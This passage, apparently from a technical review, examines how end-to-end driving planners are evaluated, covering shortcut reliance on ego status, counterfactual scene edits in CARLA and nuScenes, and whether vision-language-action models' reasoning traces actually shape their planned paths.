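| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37 | 6.60 |
| UniAD, no ego status | 1.03 | 0.77 | 3.99 |
| UniAD, with ego status | 0.46 | 0.37 | 3.24 |
| VAD-Base, no ego status | 1.25 | 1.09 | 7.00 |
| VAD-Base, with ego status | 0.37 | 0.33 | 5.06 |

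Ego-MLP had the lowest displacement error in this comparison, and its collision rate was about the same as those of the camera-based planners with ego status. Without ego status, both camera-based planners had larger displacement errors than a car that just kept going. But Ego-MLP's plans crossed the road edge about twice as often as those of UniAD with ego status.

Two planners can get the same score in different ways, so similar scores don't prove that VAD-Base relies on ego status. Li and colleagues therefore changed VAD-Base's inputs. When they replaced every camera image with a blank, its scores for detecting objects and map elements fell to zero, but its displacement error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. The error rose to 6.16 metres when they set the velocity reading to zero and left the images alone.

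By the same arithmetic as for CausalVAD, blanking the images moved the plan by at most 0.83 metres on average, while setting the velocity to zero moved it by at least 5.79 metres. Speed is a legitimate input, so the small response to blank images is the more worrying result, because blanking removed every pedestrian and stopped car from view. The collision rate did rise from 0.33% to 0.54% without the images, and an average over mostly straight driving can hide a few scenes in which they mattered a lot.

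Displacement error can even get worse when a planner learns more about the road. Li and colleagues trained their own simple camera-based planner, then trained a version that also had to detect map elements. The displacement error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres. The collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% on turns, which made up only about 13% of the test scenes, but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads.

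The collision rate has a similar weakness because it doesn't count road-edge crossings. UniAD's optional final step, which adjusts the planned path to avoid other road users, lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%.

### Putting the planners in control

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, rebuilt nuScenes scenes as photorealistic simulations that a planner could drive through. When UniAD controlled the car, its displacement error was much larger than in open loop, and the gap grew the further ahead it planned. Poor image quality is unlikely to explain the gap, because in open loop three planners made almost the same errors on the rebuilt images as on the real ones.

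Lin and colleagues also tested AD-MLP, another network without cameras, which receives the car's past path as well as its ego status. AD-MLP had done well on nuScenes in open loop, but here it completed only 13.4% of its route on average, compared with 39.4% for UniAD and 50.1% for VAD. It had the best collision score of the three because it hardly moved. Lin and colleagues had trained it on their own simulated data, so it was not exactly the same network that had done well on nuScenes.

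Some newer open-loop tests assess a plan's safety instead of its distance from the expert's path. NAVSIM, the best known, checks a four-second plan against a map and the recorded traffic. Its original score is

NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12.

NC falls to zero if the car causes a collision, and DAC falls to zero if the car leaves the drivable area. TTC measures how close in time the car comes to a collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route.

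This score predicts closed-loop driving much better than displacement error does. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compared published results using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Across eight planners, the correlation between NAVSIM score and Bench2Drive driving score was 0.90. If displacement error were a useful measure, its correlation with driving score would be close to −1, since lower errors should go with better driving. The study reports −0.36 across seven planners, although the seven pairs of scores it lists give only −0.14. With so few planners, neither value can be distinguished from zero.

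Eight planners are not many either, and they may rank alike on both tests because newer planners are better overall. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that open-loop and closed-loop scores correlated strongly when the simulation lasted four seconds, the length of a plan, but much less in simulations of 8 to 16 seconds. It also tested DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2, which adds reinforcement learning based on an open-loop score. The newer version scores higher on NAVSIM, but in eight-second closed-loop runs it scored 29.81, against 43.29 for the original and 91.14 for the human expert.

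Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of score partly to unfamiliar simulated images, but mainly to training. The planners learn to produce a good four-second plan, while a car in a closed loop carries out only the start of each plan before making another. Without retraining DiffusionDrive, the researchers adjusted its image features and changed how it chose among its candidate paths. Its score rose from 45.30 to 62.68 in traffic that reacted to the car. The new selection method relies on an accurate map and knowledge of how other vehicles are moving, so some of the gain probably comes from better information. Still, the planner had been producing better paths than the ones it chose. A planner can therefore do well on recordings and badly when it has to drive for reasons other than shortcuts.

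### Failing a simple turn

In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 269 ordinary turns at junctions from three photorealistic simulators and tested six leading driving models. Four of the six had NAVSIM scores, and on NAVSIM's recorded turns 86% to 95% of their plans succeeded under a strict rule. In closed loop, under a more relaxed rule, the six models passed 36% of the turns on average, while replays of the human drives passed 88% to 100%. Only about one in ten failures was a collision with another vehicle caused by the model. More often, the car left the road or hit something beside it.

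Gao and colleagues started the same turn from slightly different positions and found that a model could pass from one and fail from another, even when the two approaches looked almost identical. They then tested three policies again on turns that each had passed, this time rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction. Rotating it in the direction that each policy handled worse made the policies fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused only one failure in 176 runs.

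By contrast, when Gao and colleagues rotated each plan by the car's heading error, typically less than 2 degrees, about half of the failed turns succeeded. Rotating the plans by the same angle in a random direction rescued 3 of 71, so the direction of the correction mattered. These experiments trace the failure to a heading error that the models don't correct enough, but they don't identify which input or internal feature is responsible. On NAVSIM, the car is always on or near the human's path, so the models never have to correct errors caused by their own driving.

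### When recordings are more informative

Two other benchmarks suggest that open-loop tests can be useful. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested 15 vision-language models, which take in images and text, on 14,000 questions about recorded scenes and then on driving in 100 simulated scenarios. The rank correlation between question scores and closed-loop driving performance was 0.664 for questions about what is in the scene, 0.596 for questions that require combining camera views or moments in time, and 0.418 for questions about what will happen next. With only 15 models, the 0.418 correlation could easily be due to chance.

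*DriveHierarchy* also reports an experiment in which training one model on the types of question it had answered worst raised its closed-loop score from 0.9 to 8.0, although the training included no closed-loop driving. This is better evidence than a correlation that question answering and driving are connected. But training on each of three different groups of questions alone raised the score by similar amounts, between 3.7 and 4.3 points, so the benefit may come from seeing more driving data of any kind. Most of the models could also barely drive, with an average score of 12.6 for the best model and 1.1 for the median model. These results are about answering questions, so they don't support using displacement error to judge driving.

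Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveE2E*, compared displacement error with closed-loop success in 800 traffic scenes that they recorded at 15 Beijing intersections and rebuilt in CARLA. AD-MLP, which uses no cameras, had an average error of 8.36 metres and a success rate of 1%. VAD had an error of 0.89 metres and a success rate of 35%, while UniAD had 1.08 metres and 47%. AD-MLP therefore came last on both measures, but the ranking of the other two depended on the measure. Yu and colleagues conclude that open-loop tests have some value when the recorded driving is varied enough.

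That seems right in principle, since a car's current speed is a poor guide to what it will do at a busy intersection. But AD-MLP's error was 4.98 metres after only one second. A planner that assumed the car would continue at its current speed would be that far off only if the car were braking or accelerating at about 10 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit for an ordinary car. AD-MLP probably did worse than a planner with the same inputs could have done, so the result may exaggerate how well varied recordings expose a planner that relies on ego status.

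A poor score on varied recordings is therefore some evidence that a planner is missing information it needs, but scores alone do not show which information a successful planner used. Using their audit method, *CADET*, Guo and colleagues also found that displacement error barely changes when what a planner relies on changes. Recordings are much more useful when researchers change an input and compare the new plan with the old one, as Li and colleagues did with blank images.

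### Familiar routes

Closed-loop tests make it harder to copy the expert's speed, because the car's speed now results from the planner's own actions. But other shortcuts, such as braking for mailboxes, can still work on the test routes and fail elsewhere.

Gao and colleagues found that policies did much better on familiar benchmarks. Five of the seven policies they tested, including their own, had a home benchmark, meaning one that their developers had trained on or reported results for. These five passed an average of 64% of turns on their home benchmarks and 36% on the other two. One of them, WA-JEPA, passed 68% on its home benchmark and 9% on another. Shortcuts are one possible reason. Another is that each simulator uses its own controller to turn plans into steering. Changing the controller on one benchmark halved the number of turns that Gao and colleagues' own policy passed.

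Gao and colleagues did find a shortcut in that policy after giving it extra training, in which they pushed the car off its line at junctions and trained the policy to steer back. The policy learned to recover from such pushes but got no better at ordinary turns. When they then shifted the route in its navigation input by 1.75 metres, its planned path moved by 38% of that distance, twice as far as the path of a policy trained equally long without the pushes. The policy was steering by its navigation input, as TransFuser v5 did with its target point.

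One of the simulators, Odyssey, supplies a route that can be metres away from the correct lane at corners. With that route, the retrained policy passed 2 of 12 turns that it had driven cleanly before the extra training. When Gao and colleagues replaced the route with one that followed the lane accurately, the policy passed 11 of the 12.

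## What do driving planners do when the scene is changed in a controlled way?

Researchers can test what a planner relies on by changing one thing in a scene and comparing the new plan with the old one. Removing a stopped vehicle from the lane should change the plan, but removing a mailbox should not.

A planner needs to pass both kinds of test, because either one is easy to pass alone. A planner that never changes speed passes the test of ignoring a mailbox, and one that stops for every object in sight passes the test of reacting to the stopped vehicle.

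Software engineers use the same approach when they cannot specify a program's exact correct output. They write metamorphic relations, which state how the output should respond to a change in the input. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses 11 such relations for simulated driving. One says that a car should slow down when a vehicle appears in front of it, and another that a car avoiding an obstacle should keep the same steering when more road users appear. The second is right only if the new road users stay out of the car's way, so writing even a simple relation requires judging which changes matter.

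The direction in which a planner moves its path matters as well as the distance. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) describes tests that inserted hazards into driving scenes. Some planners moved their path a long way but in the wrong direction, or did not move it far enough to avoid the hazard.

A planner may also react to the editing itself. To check, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) compares the change in the plan from removing a pedestrian with the change from a large edit that should make no difference. If the two changes are equally large, the first is poor evidence that the planner relies on the pedestrian. The tests also set the car's speed to 4 or 8 metres per second, because a car that was stationary in the recording has little reason to react to a pedestrian. At these speeds, the pedestrian is on the car's planned path.

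*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) starts with an empty road and adds each object alone to catch hazards that duplicate each other, such as two vehicles blocking the same lane. But this can miss objects that matter only in combination. For example, an oncoming car may matter only because a parked van forces the driver across the centre line, so adding the car alone would change nothing.

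Duplication can also mislead on a larger scale. In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a team at Baidu set whole types of input to zero while a planner drove in CARLA. Driving got much worse without the features computed from the cameras and laser scanner. It hardly changed without the separate inputs for obstacles, stop signs or the map, and the team concluded that these had little effect on planning. But the sensor features can show the same obstacles, so the result may only mean that the separate obstacle input repeated information the planner already had.

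### Deleting road users from recordings

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran an early large test of this kind at Google and Waymo. They tested motion forecasting models, which here predicted where the self-driving car that made the recordings would go next.

Five people watched each 20-second clip and marked every road user that influenced the car's driving. A road user counted as causal if any of the five marked it, and 24% of the causal ones had only one vote. The researchers chose this broad definition so that they could safely delete the others. Even so, only 13% of the road users in an average scene counted as causal.

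Each model proposes six paths, and its error is the average distance between the best of the six and the path the car really took. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted all the non-causal road users, the error of one model, MultiPath++, rose from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. That looks harmless, but the average hides much larger changes, because the error fell in 43% of scenes and these cancelled out many of the increases. The researchers therefore averaged the size of the change in each scene, ignoring its sign:

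(1/n) Σ |error after deletion − error before deletion|.

For MultiPath++, this was 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original error. Across the six model versions tested, the percentage ranged from 25% to 38%.

Roelofs and colleagues found that deleting the causal road users changed the error by 0.145 metres, averaged over the models. Deleting an equal number of non-causal road users changed it by 0.051 metres. Deleting all the non-causal road users changed it by 0.131 metres, but this removed far more road users than deleting the causal ones. The models did distinguish between the two groups, although they also responded to road users that should have made no difference.

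Some of this sensitivity probably comes from shortcuts. Models that had overfitted their training data reacted more strongly to the deletions. In some scenes, deleting the other vehicles led to predictions that broke the rules of the road map, as if the model had been using those vehicles to infer where the road was. But a model could also fail in a scene stripped of most of its traffic simply because its training data included few scenes like it.

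When one model was trained with some stationary road users randomly deleted, the average change fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and the model's predictions became more accurate. This fits either explanation, because the training discourages the shortcut and also makes emptier scenes familiar.

### Moving a construction site

*Causal Agents* measured predictions of a recorded path. PlanT 2.0 is a planner that can also drive, and its design makes it unusually easy to test. Its input is a simple drawing of the road and a list of nearby objects, not camera images. Each object has a type, a speed, and a box showing its position and size, so a researcher can move a construction site by editing a few numbers. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez chose PlanT 2.0 for their object-removal tests for the same reason.

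In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained the planner to imitate PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert used in *LEAD*. They first tested how well it drove. On Bench2Drive, its driving score was 92.4 (the expert's was 97.02) and its success rate was 83.8% (the expert's was 92.27%). On Longest6 v2 it scored 74.7, slightly above the expert's 73. It did much worse on CARLA's 12-kilometre validation routes, with a distance-adjusted score of 28.6 compared with the expert's 61.55.

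The researchers then edited scenes to see how the plans changed. In CARLA, a construction site is a large warning sign with cones behind it, and PlanT 2.0 correctly steers around a site in its own lane. When the researchers moved the site to the opposite lane or the side of the road, the planner still swerved as if the site were in front of it. When they left the sign in the lane and removed the cones, it planned to drive straight into the sign.

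This shortcut would work on the training data because the only static obstacles in PlanT 2.0's input came from construction scenarios, which varied very little. A planner could imitate the expert by changing lanes whenever cones appeared, wherever they were. PDM-Lite's lane changes in the recordings were also nearly all alike, so the planner had largely memorised the manoeuvre. When the researchers placed the car closer to the obstacle, the planner kept the same gradual path and would have hit the obstacle.

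In another test, a car was waiting to pass an obstacle while oncoming traffic filled the other lane. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the car in place and recorded the planned speed. In all four scenes they tried, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed when the car was rotated about 10 to 15 degrees, even though the oncoming traffic was still there.

The expert, PDM-Lite, overtakes only when the other lane is clear, and the data contains only successful drives, so whenever a car was at that angle in the recordings, the other lane was clear. The heading results from the expert's decision to overtake, just as the brake light on the dashboard results from braking, but the planner had learned to treat the heading as a reason to overtake. The training data already included small random shifts and rotations, which weakened the effect but did not remove it.

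In another scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the planner's car. As the planner's car was moved closer to the parked car, the planner chose lower speeds, as it should. But at distances below 6 metres, it planned to drive at 36 kilometres per hour into the path of the car pulling out.

This failure starts in training, where PlanT 2.0 learns to predict the expert's position up to two seconds ahead, including braking that the expert has not yet begun. The arrangement of parked cars in this scenario appears nowhere else in CARLA, so the planner can recognise it and brake before a parked car pulls out. But CARLA uses the speed of the planner's car to decide when the parked car pulls out, so braking early delays that moment. The planner then ends up close to a car that is still parked, a situation missing from its training data.

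PlanT 2.0 doesn't receive the car's speed as an input. In early experiments, adding the speed made it drive worse, which Gerstenecker and colleagues attributed to causal confusion. But a planner needs some estimate of the car's speed to predict how soon it can stop, and PlanT 2.0 seems to use the speed limit as a substitute. When the researchers raised the limit from 50 to 100 and then 120 kilometres per hour, it planned to stop closer to a crossing pedestrian. They infer that it treats a high limit as a sign that the car is going fast and needs a longer distance to brake. On a fast road, the planner might then make a slow car ease off the brake, or even accelerate, to match the braking it learned from the expert.

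The rotation test covered four scenes, but most of the other tests used a single edited example. They show that the planner can fail in these ways but give little idea of how often. Gerstenecker and colleagues' explanations fit the recordings well but remain untested, because they did not retrain the planner on more varied data. The planner receives exact object positions, so its failures cannot come from poor vision. A planner that uses cameras might learn different shortcuts, such as responding to the colour of the cones.

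### Driving the same route twice

In *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), the same researchers tested whole drives in CARLA, including those of planners that use cameras. They built 100 pairs of routes, averaging 219 metres. Each pair has the same location and traffic, but one route uses a standard CARLA situation, or none, and the other introduces a change that the planners had not seen in training. The changes fall into 17 classes, which the researchers sort into four types:

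- an irrelevant object that the car should ignore, such as a construction site in the opposite lane;
- an unfamiliar obstacle to steer around, such as a car parked at an odd angle;
- an unfamiliar reason to slow down or stop, such as a deer crossing in place of a pedestrian;
- a situation that calls for new behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

They summarised each planner's driving score DS and success rate SR by their harmonic mean,

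HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR),

which is low if either of the two is low. SimLingo, a camera-based model that can also describe its driving in words, scored 80.9 on the familiar routes and 62.2 on the changed ones, a relative drop of 23.1%. Across seven learned planners, the average drop was 16.3% in the harmonic mean and 22.8% in the success rate.

A planner that drives poorly can still show only a small drop, or even a gain. UniAD's harmonic mean rose by 84% on routes with an unfamiliar obstacle to steer around, but only from about 7 to 13. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore concentrated on the four planners that drove reasonably well on familiar routes. The TransFuser++ planner in the table uses both a camera and a laser scanner.

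| Change in harmonic mean (%) | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant object | +4.1 | −5.9 | −2.2 | −13.7 | −4.4 |
| Unfamiliar reason to slow or stop | −5.6 | −9.0 | −7.8 | −6.2 | −7.2 |
| Unfamiliar obstacle to steer around | −27.1 | −32.2 | −30.6 | −44.4 | −33.6 |
| New behaviour needed | −46.6 | −64.2 | −43.9 | −59.7 | −53.6 |

The planners mostly ignored irrelevant objects, but the driving score does not reflect some of their overreactions. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% more slowly on these routes, which affects the driving score and success rate only if it leads to an infraction. PlanT 2.0 also swerved widely around a mailbox on the centre line, although the car could have passed it by staying in its lane. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute the swerve to the mailbox standing where a cone would stand in a construction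 site.

The routes with altered construction sites give the clearest evidence of shortcuts. When the researchers removed the cones but left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0, which confirms the earlier finding in actual driving. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33.15 to 0 when the sign was missing. Each pair of routes differs only in part of the obstacle, so the drop comes from losing a familiar cue.

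Planners coped better with unfamiliar reasons to stop. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ recognised upright, long-legged animals, such as deer and zebras, as reasons to brake more often than they did pigs or crocodiles. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided more often at junctions when the vehicle driving through without the right of way was an ordinary car instead of an emergency vehicle. In CARLA's standard scenarios, only emergency vehicles do this.

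The largest drops are harder to interpret because they combine the effect of an unfamiliar scene with that of a harder task. In all four classes that need new behaviour, the familiar route lacks the hazard found on the changed route. A planner drives down an open road on one and meets a road full of trucks on the other. A fairer test of unfamiliarity would compare the road full of trucks with a blocked road that the planner knew from training. The harder task is possible, since a version of PDM-Lite that the researchers extended for these situations succeeded on 95.3% of all the changed routes.

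The failures are still serious. On fully blocked roads, PlanT 2.0's score fell by 69.5%, although it receives the exact position of every vehicle. In one run, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed. Another class of scenes had a wall across the road, usually with a life-size photograph of a road on it. All four planners' scores fell from around 100 to zero. The photograph might explain the failure of a planner with only cameras, but TransFuser++ also had a laser scanner that measures distance.

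*Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) points out that the driving score can rank a car that forces its way past a blockage above one that stops, and that comparing two versions of a route does not show how large a change the planner can handle. The paper instead varies one measured factor, such as the gap in oncoming traffic, in many steps to find where the planner's behaviour changes. The rotation test on PlanT 2.0 worked the same way.

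Planners' scores on Fail2Drive have since improved. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compiles results for several newer planners and adds those of its own, a version of SimLingo that writes out its reasoning only when this seems likely to help. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) adds a supervising system to an existing driving model.

| Planner | Success on familiar routes (%) | Success on changed routes (%) | Relative drop (%) |
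|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6 |
| BLUE | 84.0 | 59.0 | 29.8 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2 |
| TransFuser v6 | 93.3 | 70.7 | 24.3 |
| BevAD | 83.3 | 68.7 | 17.6 |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0 | 75.0 | 21.1 |
| BridgeDrive with ROSE-Drive | 99.0 | 94.0 | 5.1 |

TransFuser v6 succeeded on more of the changed routes than TransFuser++, but its relative drop was slightly larger, so driving better overall had not made it less sensitive to the changes. Combining BridgeDrive with ROSE-Drive nearly closed the gap. Because the gain came from the combined system, it doesn't show that BridgeDrive itself came to rely on different features.

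*RoG-DAgger* (2026) retrains a driving model on situations the model got itself into before an expert had to take over, much as DAgger does. On the changed routes, the retrained model's success rate was about 8 percentage points higher than SimLingo's. Its training scenarios had not included a fully blocked road, but it slowed and stopped at blocked roads where SimLingo often kept its speed and crashed.

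### Auditing a planner object by object

*Fail2Drive* uses human judgement to decide, for each pair of routes, whether the change should matter. *CADET*, the audit by Guo and colleagues, automates that judgement so that it can cover every object a planner detects. It calculates each object's influence, Ĩ, by dividing the planner's reliance on that object by the largest reliance in the scene, so Ĩ lies between 0 and 1.

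Guo and colleagues compare this with their outside standard of relevance, which they call the physics prior:

ρ = c × max(π, τ) × ω.

Here c is the detector's confidence that the object is there, and π is how much the object or its predicted movement overlaps the corridor the car will drive through. The term τ is higher when the object could collide with the car sooner. The weight ω depends on the type of object and is higher for pedestrians and cyclists.

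Suppose the detector is 90% sure that it sees a mailbox beside the road. The mailbox overlaps the corridor by 0.07 and is not on a collision course. With a weight of 1, its prior is 0.9 × 0.07 × 1 ≈ 0.06. These inputs are invented, but the result matches the average prior for mailboxes in Guo and colleagues' simple test scenes.

The score for unjustified reliance is high when influence is high and the prior is low:

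score = Ĩ × (1 − ρ) × (1 + λσ).

The last factor raises the score of objects whose influence varies between conditions such as rain and sun, but it did not affect the scores in the 400 test scenes. Mailboxes in those scenes had an average influence of 0.84 and a prior of 0.06, which gives a score of 0.84 × (1 − 0.06) = 0.79. The audit flags any object that scores above 0.5, so it would flag the average mailbox. The average vehicle in or entering the car's path has an influence of 0.76 and a prior of 0.78, which gives a score of 0.17. A separate rule then sets this score to zero, as it does for any object with a prior of at least 0.6.

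Guo and colleagues had built shortcuts into the mock planner, so they could check whether the audit's flags were correct. The audit found 89% of the shortcuts, and 95% of the objects it flagged were shortcuts, which gives an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two figures) of 0.92. The alternative with the highest F1, at 0.50, was flagging objects by influence alone. It found slightly more of the shortcuts (92%), but only 34% of its flags were correct, because the planner also reacted strongly to real hazards.

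However, the test scenes suit the prior. The real hazards are in the car's path or moving into it, and nearly all the shortcut objects are off to the side, which is the same distinction the prior makes. The result is good evidence that influence and relevance need to be measured separately, but much weaker evidence that this prior recognises relevance on a real street.

Once the audit has flagged an object, the planner can be rerun with that object masked. Guo and colleagues call this test-time causal masking, and unlike *CausalVAD* it needs no retraining. In the scene where masking made the most difference, the mock planner had been slowing down for three objects beside a clear road. With those objects masked, it planned to travel 35.9 metres instead of 23.0.

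Guo and colleagues point out that one possible test of masking, deleting every object with a low prior and checking that the plan stays the same, can be satisfied by construction. If the mask has already removed those objects, there is nothing left to delete, so the plan cannot change and the mask gets a perfect 1.00, even if the prior is wrong about every object.

Guo and colleagues therefore designed a second test, which inserts a new irrelevant object beside the road and reruns the whole process, including the masking. Selective masking raised the planner's stability on this test from 0.82 to 0.97 while removing 13% of objects. The mask that removes everything with a low prior scored 0.993 but removed 67% of objects. This mask seems to nearly satisfy the test by deleting the new object as soon as it appears, although Guo and colleagues present the test as one that no mask can satisfy by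 deletion. They do warn against reading the stability score without the share of objects removed.

They also audited SparseDrive, a camera-based planner trained on real driving, using 81 moments from nuScenes. Removing an object with a high prior changed the plan 9.5 times as much, on average, as removing one with a low prior. This is encouraging, but the two groups are defined by the prior. The ratio therefore shows that SparseDrive's plans largely match the prior on which objects matter, and both could give the same object the wrong importance.

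Guo and colleagues also report that the most influential low-prior object in a scene moved the plan about as much as an average high-prior one (0.048 against 0.046). This comparison exaggerates the problem because each scene had around 40 low-prior objects, and the largest of 40 noisy measurements is usually well above their average. Dividing by the largest movement also exaggerates it. On an empty road where no object matters much, the object that moves the plan most still gets an influence of 1. If that object is beside the road, the audit flags it even if the plan moved by a centimetre.

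Masking made little difference to SparseDrive. Its stability rose only from 0.887 to 0.896, even on the first kind of test, which Guo and colleagues say overstates the benefit of masking.

### When an object beside the road matters

The prior's weakness is more serious when masking is switched on. In another example with invented numbers, a pedestrian is standing still at the kerb, waiting to use a crossing. The detector's confidence is 0.95, and the pedestrian overlaps the car's corridor by 0.05. Even with a weight of 1.2 for pedestrians, the prior is 0.95 × 0.05 × 1.2 ≈ 0.06, the same as for the mailbox. If the planner is slowing down mainly because of this pedestrian, the influence is 1 and the score is 0.94. The audit would flag the pedestrian, and masking would delete a person the car should give way to.

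Guo and colleagues argue that masking cannot remove a real cause, because objects with a high prior are protected. But that protection fails when the prior is wrong.

An oncoming car can cause the same problem. Its prior is low while it stays in its own lane, because it doesn't overlap the corridor and isn't about to collide with anything. But it is the reason not to pull out around a parked van. PlanT 2.0 ignored oncoming cars once its own heading had changed, and masking could make a better planner ignore them too.

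A parked van is a harder case. A careful driver slows down near it because a pedestrian may step out from behind it, but the audit would count this as unjustified reliance. Yet PlanT 2.0 also slowed down near parked cars, partly because it recognised a CARLA scenario. To test whether a planner is being cautious or has memorised the scenario, a researcher could rearrange the parked cars and see whether it still slows down.

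A researcher could check the prior against human judgement by counting how many of the road users that people labelled as causal in *Causal Agents* would get a low prior. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using these labels to verify automatic measures of relevance, and they note that some stationary road users do influence the driver.

Human labels also have gaps. In a queue of five cars, the first car's braking eventually forces all the cars behind it to brake, but Roelofs and colleagues expected labellers to mark only the car directly ahead. The prior would do better here because the first car is also in the corridor.

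## Do driving models that reason in words act on the hazards they describe?

Most of the planners discussed so far output only a path. Before it plans, a vision-language-action model also writes a short explanation, called a reasoning trace, such as "slow down for the vehicle stopped ahead". If the trace determined the path, engineers could read it to find out what the model relies on. Experiments published in 2026 show that the trace influences the path in some models, but usually not by much. They also show that a model can describe a stopped vehicle in its trace and still plan to drive into it.

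### From images to words to a path

A team at the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), describe one such model in *Alpamayo-R1*. A language network receives camera images and the car's recent motion and writes the trace one piece of text at a time. A second network, the action expert, then turns random noise into a path in about ten small steps. Each step is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + δ v(xₖ, o, r).

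Here xₖ is the partly formed path, o is the images and recent motion, r is the trace, and δ is the step size. The action expert computes v, the direction in which to change the path. The path consists of an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds.

Since v depends on o as well as r, the action expert can use the images and the car's motion directly, and this design does not force it to use the trace.

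Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect the trace to improve decisions, especially in dangerous situations with few training examples. They argue that a model can reason about alternative outcomes in words before it chooses an action. Engineers can also check a written trace while the car is driving and grade it during training.

*Alpamayo-R1* tries to keep one kind of causal confusion out of its training traces. Labellers of earlier datasets often saw the whole video, so their explanations could refer to events that had not yet happened. For *Alpamayo-R1*, people and AI models labelled 700,000 video segments in two stages. They first listed the relevant objects using only the two seconds before the decision. Then they watched what the car did next, named the decision and linked it to those objects.

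The researchers fine-tuned one model to produce reasoning traces and paths, and another to produce only paths. On difficult recorded scenes, the first model's best of six proposed paths was on average 0.868 metres from the recorded path, compared with 0.994 metres for the second model. In 75 difficult closed-loop simulations, the model with traces left the road in 11% of runs and the other in 17%. The rate of close encounters with other road users was 3% with traces and 4% without, a difference within the margin of error.

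These results show that training with traces helps, but the path may still not depend on the content of a particular trace. Learning to write about stopped vehicles could improve the internal features the action expert uses, even if the words themselves do not affect the path.

The same team found that improving the traces can make them agree less often with the model's actions. They trained a small version of the model further by reinforcement learning, with another AI model grading its traces. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of traces that agreed with the planned path fell from 62% to 53%. Adding a reward for agreement raised that share to 85%. Even so, agreement doesn't show that the path depends on the words, because the same images and speed readings could produce both.

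### Braking too late for an obstacle

Cercola and colleagues tested Alpamayo-1.5, a later model with the same basic design, without retraining it. They built pairs of CARLA scenes that were identical, including the car's prior motion, except that one had a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. For each scene the model proposed six paths, and the researchers counted those on which the car would overlap the obstacle's footprint on the road.

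Of the paths in scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% entered its footprint. At six other locations, with different layouts and scenery, 65.0% did.

A probe trained to detect obstacles from the model's visual representation had an AUC of 0.998, meaning it would score a random scene with an obstacle higher than a random scene without one 99.8% of the time. Yet the model planned intrusions in every scene where the obstacle was 8 to 12 metres away. At 8 metres, most paths slowed the car almost to a stop, but too late.

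The researchers tested what the plan depended on by removing or replacing one input at a time in 120 clips of real driving. Removing the car's motion history changed the planned distance along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Replacing the reasoning trace had the smallest effect. Sideways movement depended much more on the cameras. In another 120 clips of unusual events, such as roadworks and dense pedestrian traffic, motion history still had about 12 times as much effect as vision on movement along the road.

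As with VAD-Base on nuScenes, this ratio alone doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut, because speed is a legitimate input. Cercola and colleagues also looked at 273 real moments with a stationary object ahead, and found that the planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.645) but hardly at all with the distance to the object (0.009). Most of those objects were vehicles parked at the kerb that required no braking, so a good planner might produce similar numbers. The matched CARLA scenes are better evidence, because the obstacle there required a response and the model's was too weak.

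In another test, the researchers placed a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead and turned it from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of reasoning traces that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the average planned distance hardly changed, increasing by 0.41 metres.

The researchers treat this as supporting evidence only, since turning the vehicle changes the image as well as the trace. Most paths at 8 metres already involved hard braking, which may have left little room for a stronger response. If the 8 metres was measured to the vehicle's centre, turning an ordinary car sideways would also move its nearest edge more than a metre further away, so a slightly longer path might be reasonable.

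To see whether the model would correct itself as it got closer, Cercola and colleagues also ran two closed-loop tests in simulations rebuilt from real recordings. In the first, they placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in the car's lane. Across the 24 scenes, the rate of front collisions rose from about one in four to about four in five. The model drove 18 of the scenes without a collision when the lane was clear, but it had a collision in 13 of those 18 when the vehicle was there. Gentle braking, at no more than 1.4 metres per second squared, would have been enough to stop in time.

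The second test used a vehicle that was already driving ahead of the car instead of inserting one. The vehicle either continued as recorded or stopped at a position it had occupied in the recording. In 24 scenes, the car had to brake to avoid the stopped vehicle. The model slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with the run where the vehicle kept moving, but still hit it in 13 of those scenes. There were no such collisions when the vehicle kept moving.

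### What the guidance result proves

Cercola and colleagues consider three possible causes. Information about the obstacle may be missing from the model, the action expert may be unable to produce a path that stops in time, or the model may have the information and the ability but fail to connect them. The probe makes the first unlikely in the CARLA scenes. To test the second, the researchers added a term to each step that forms the path:

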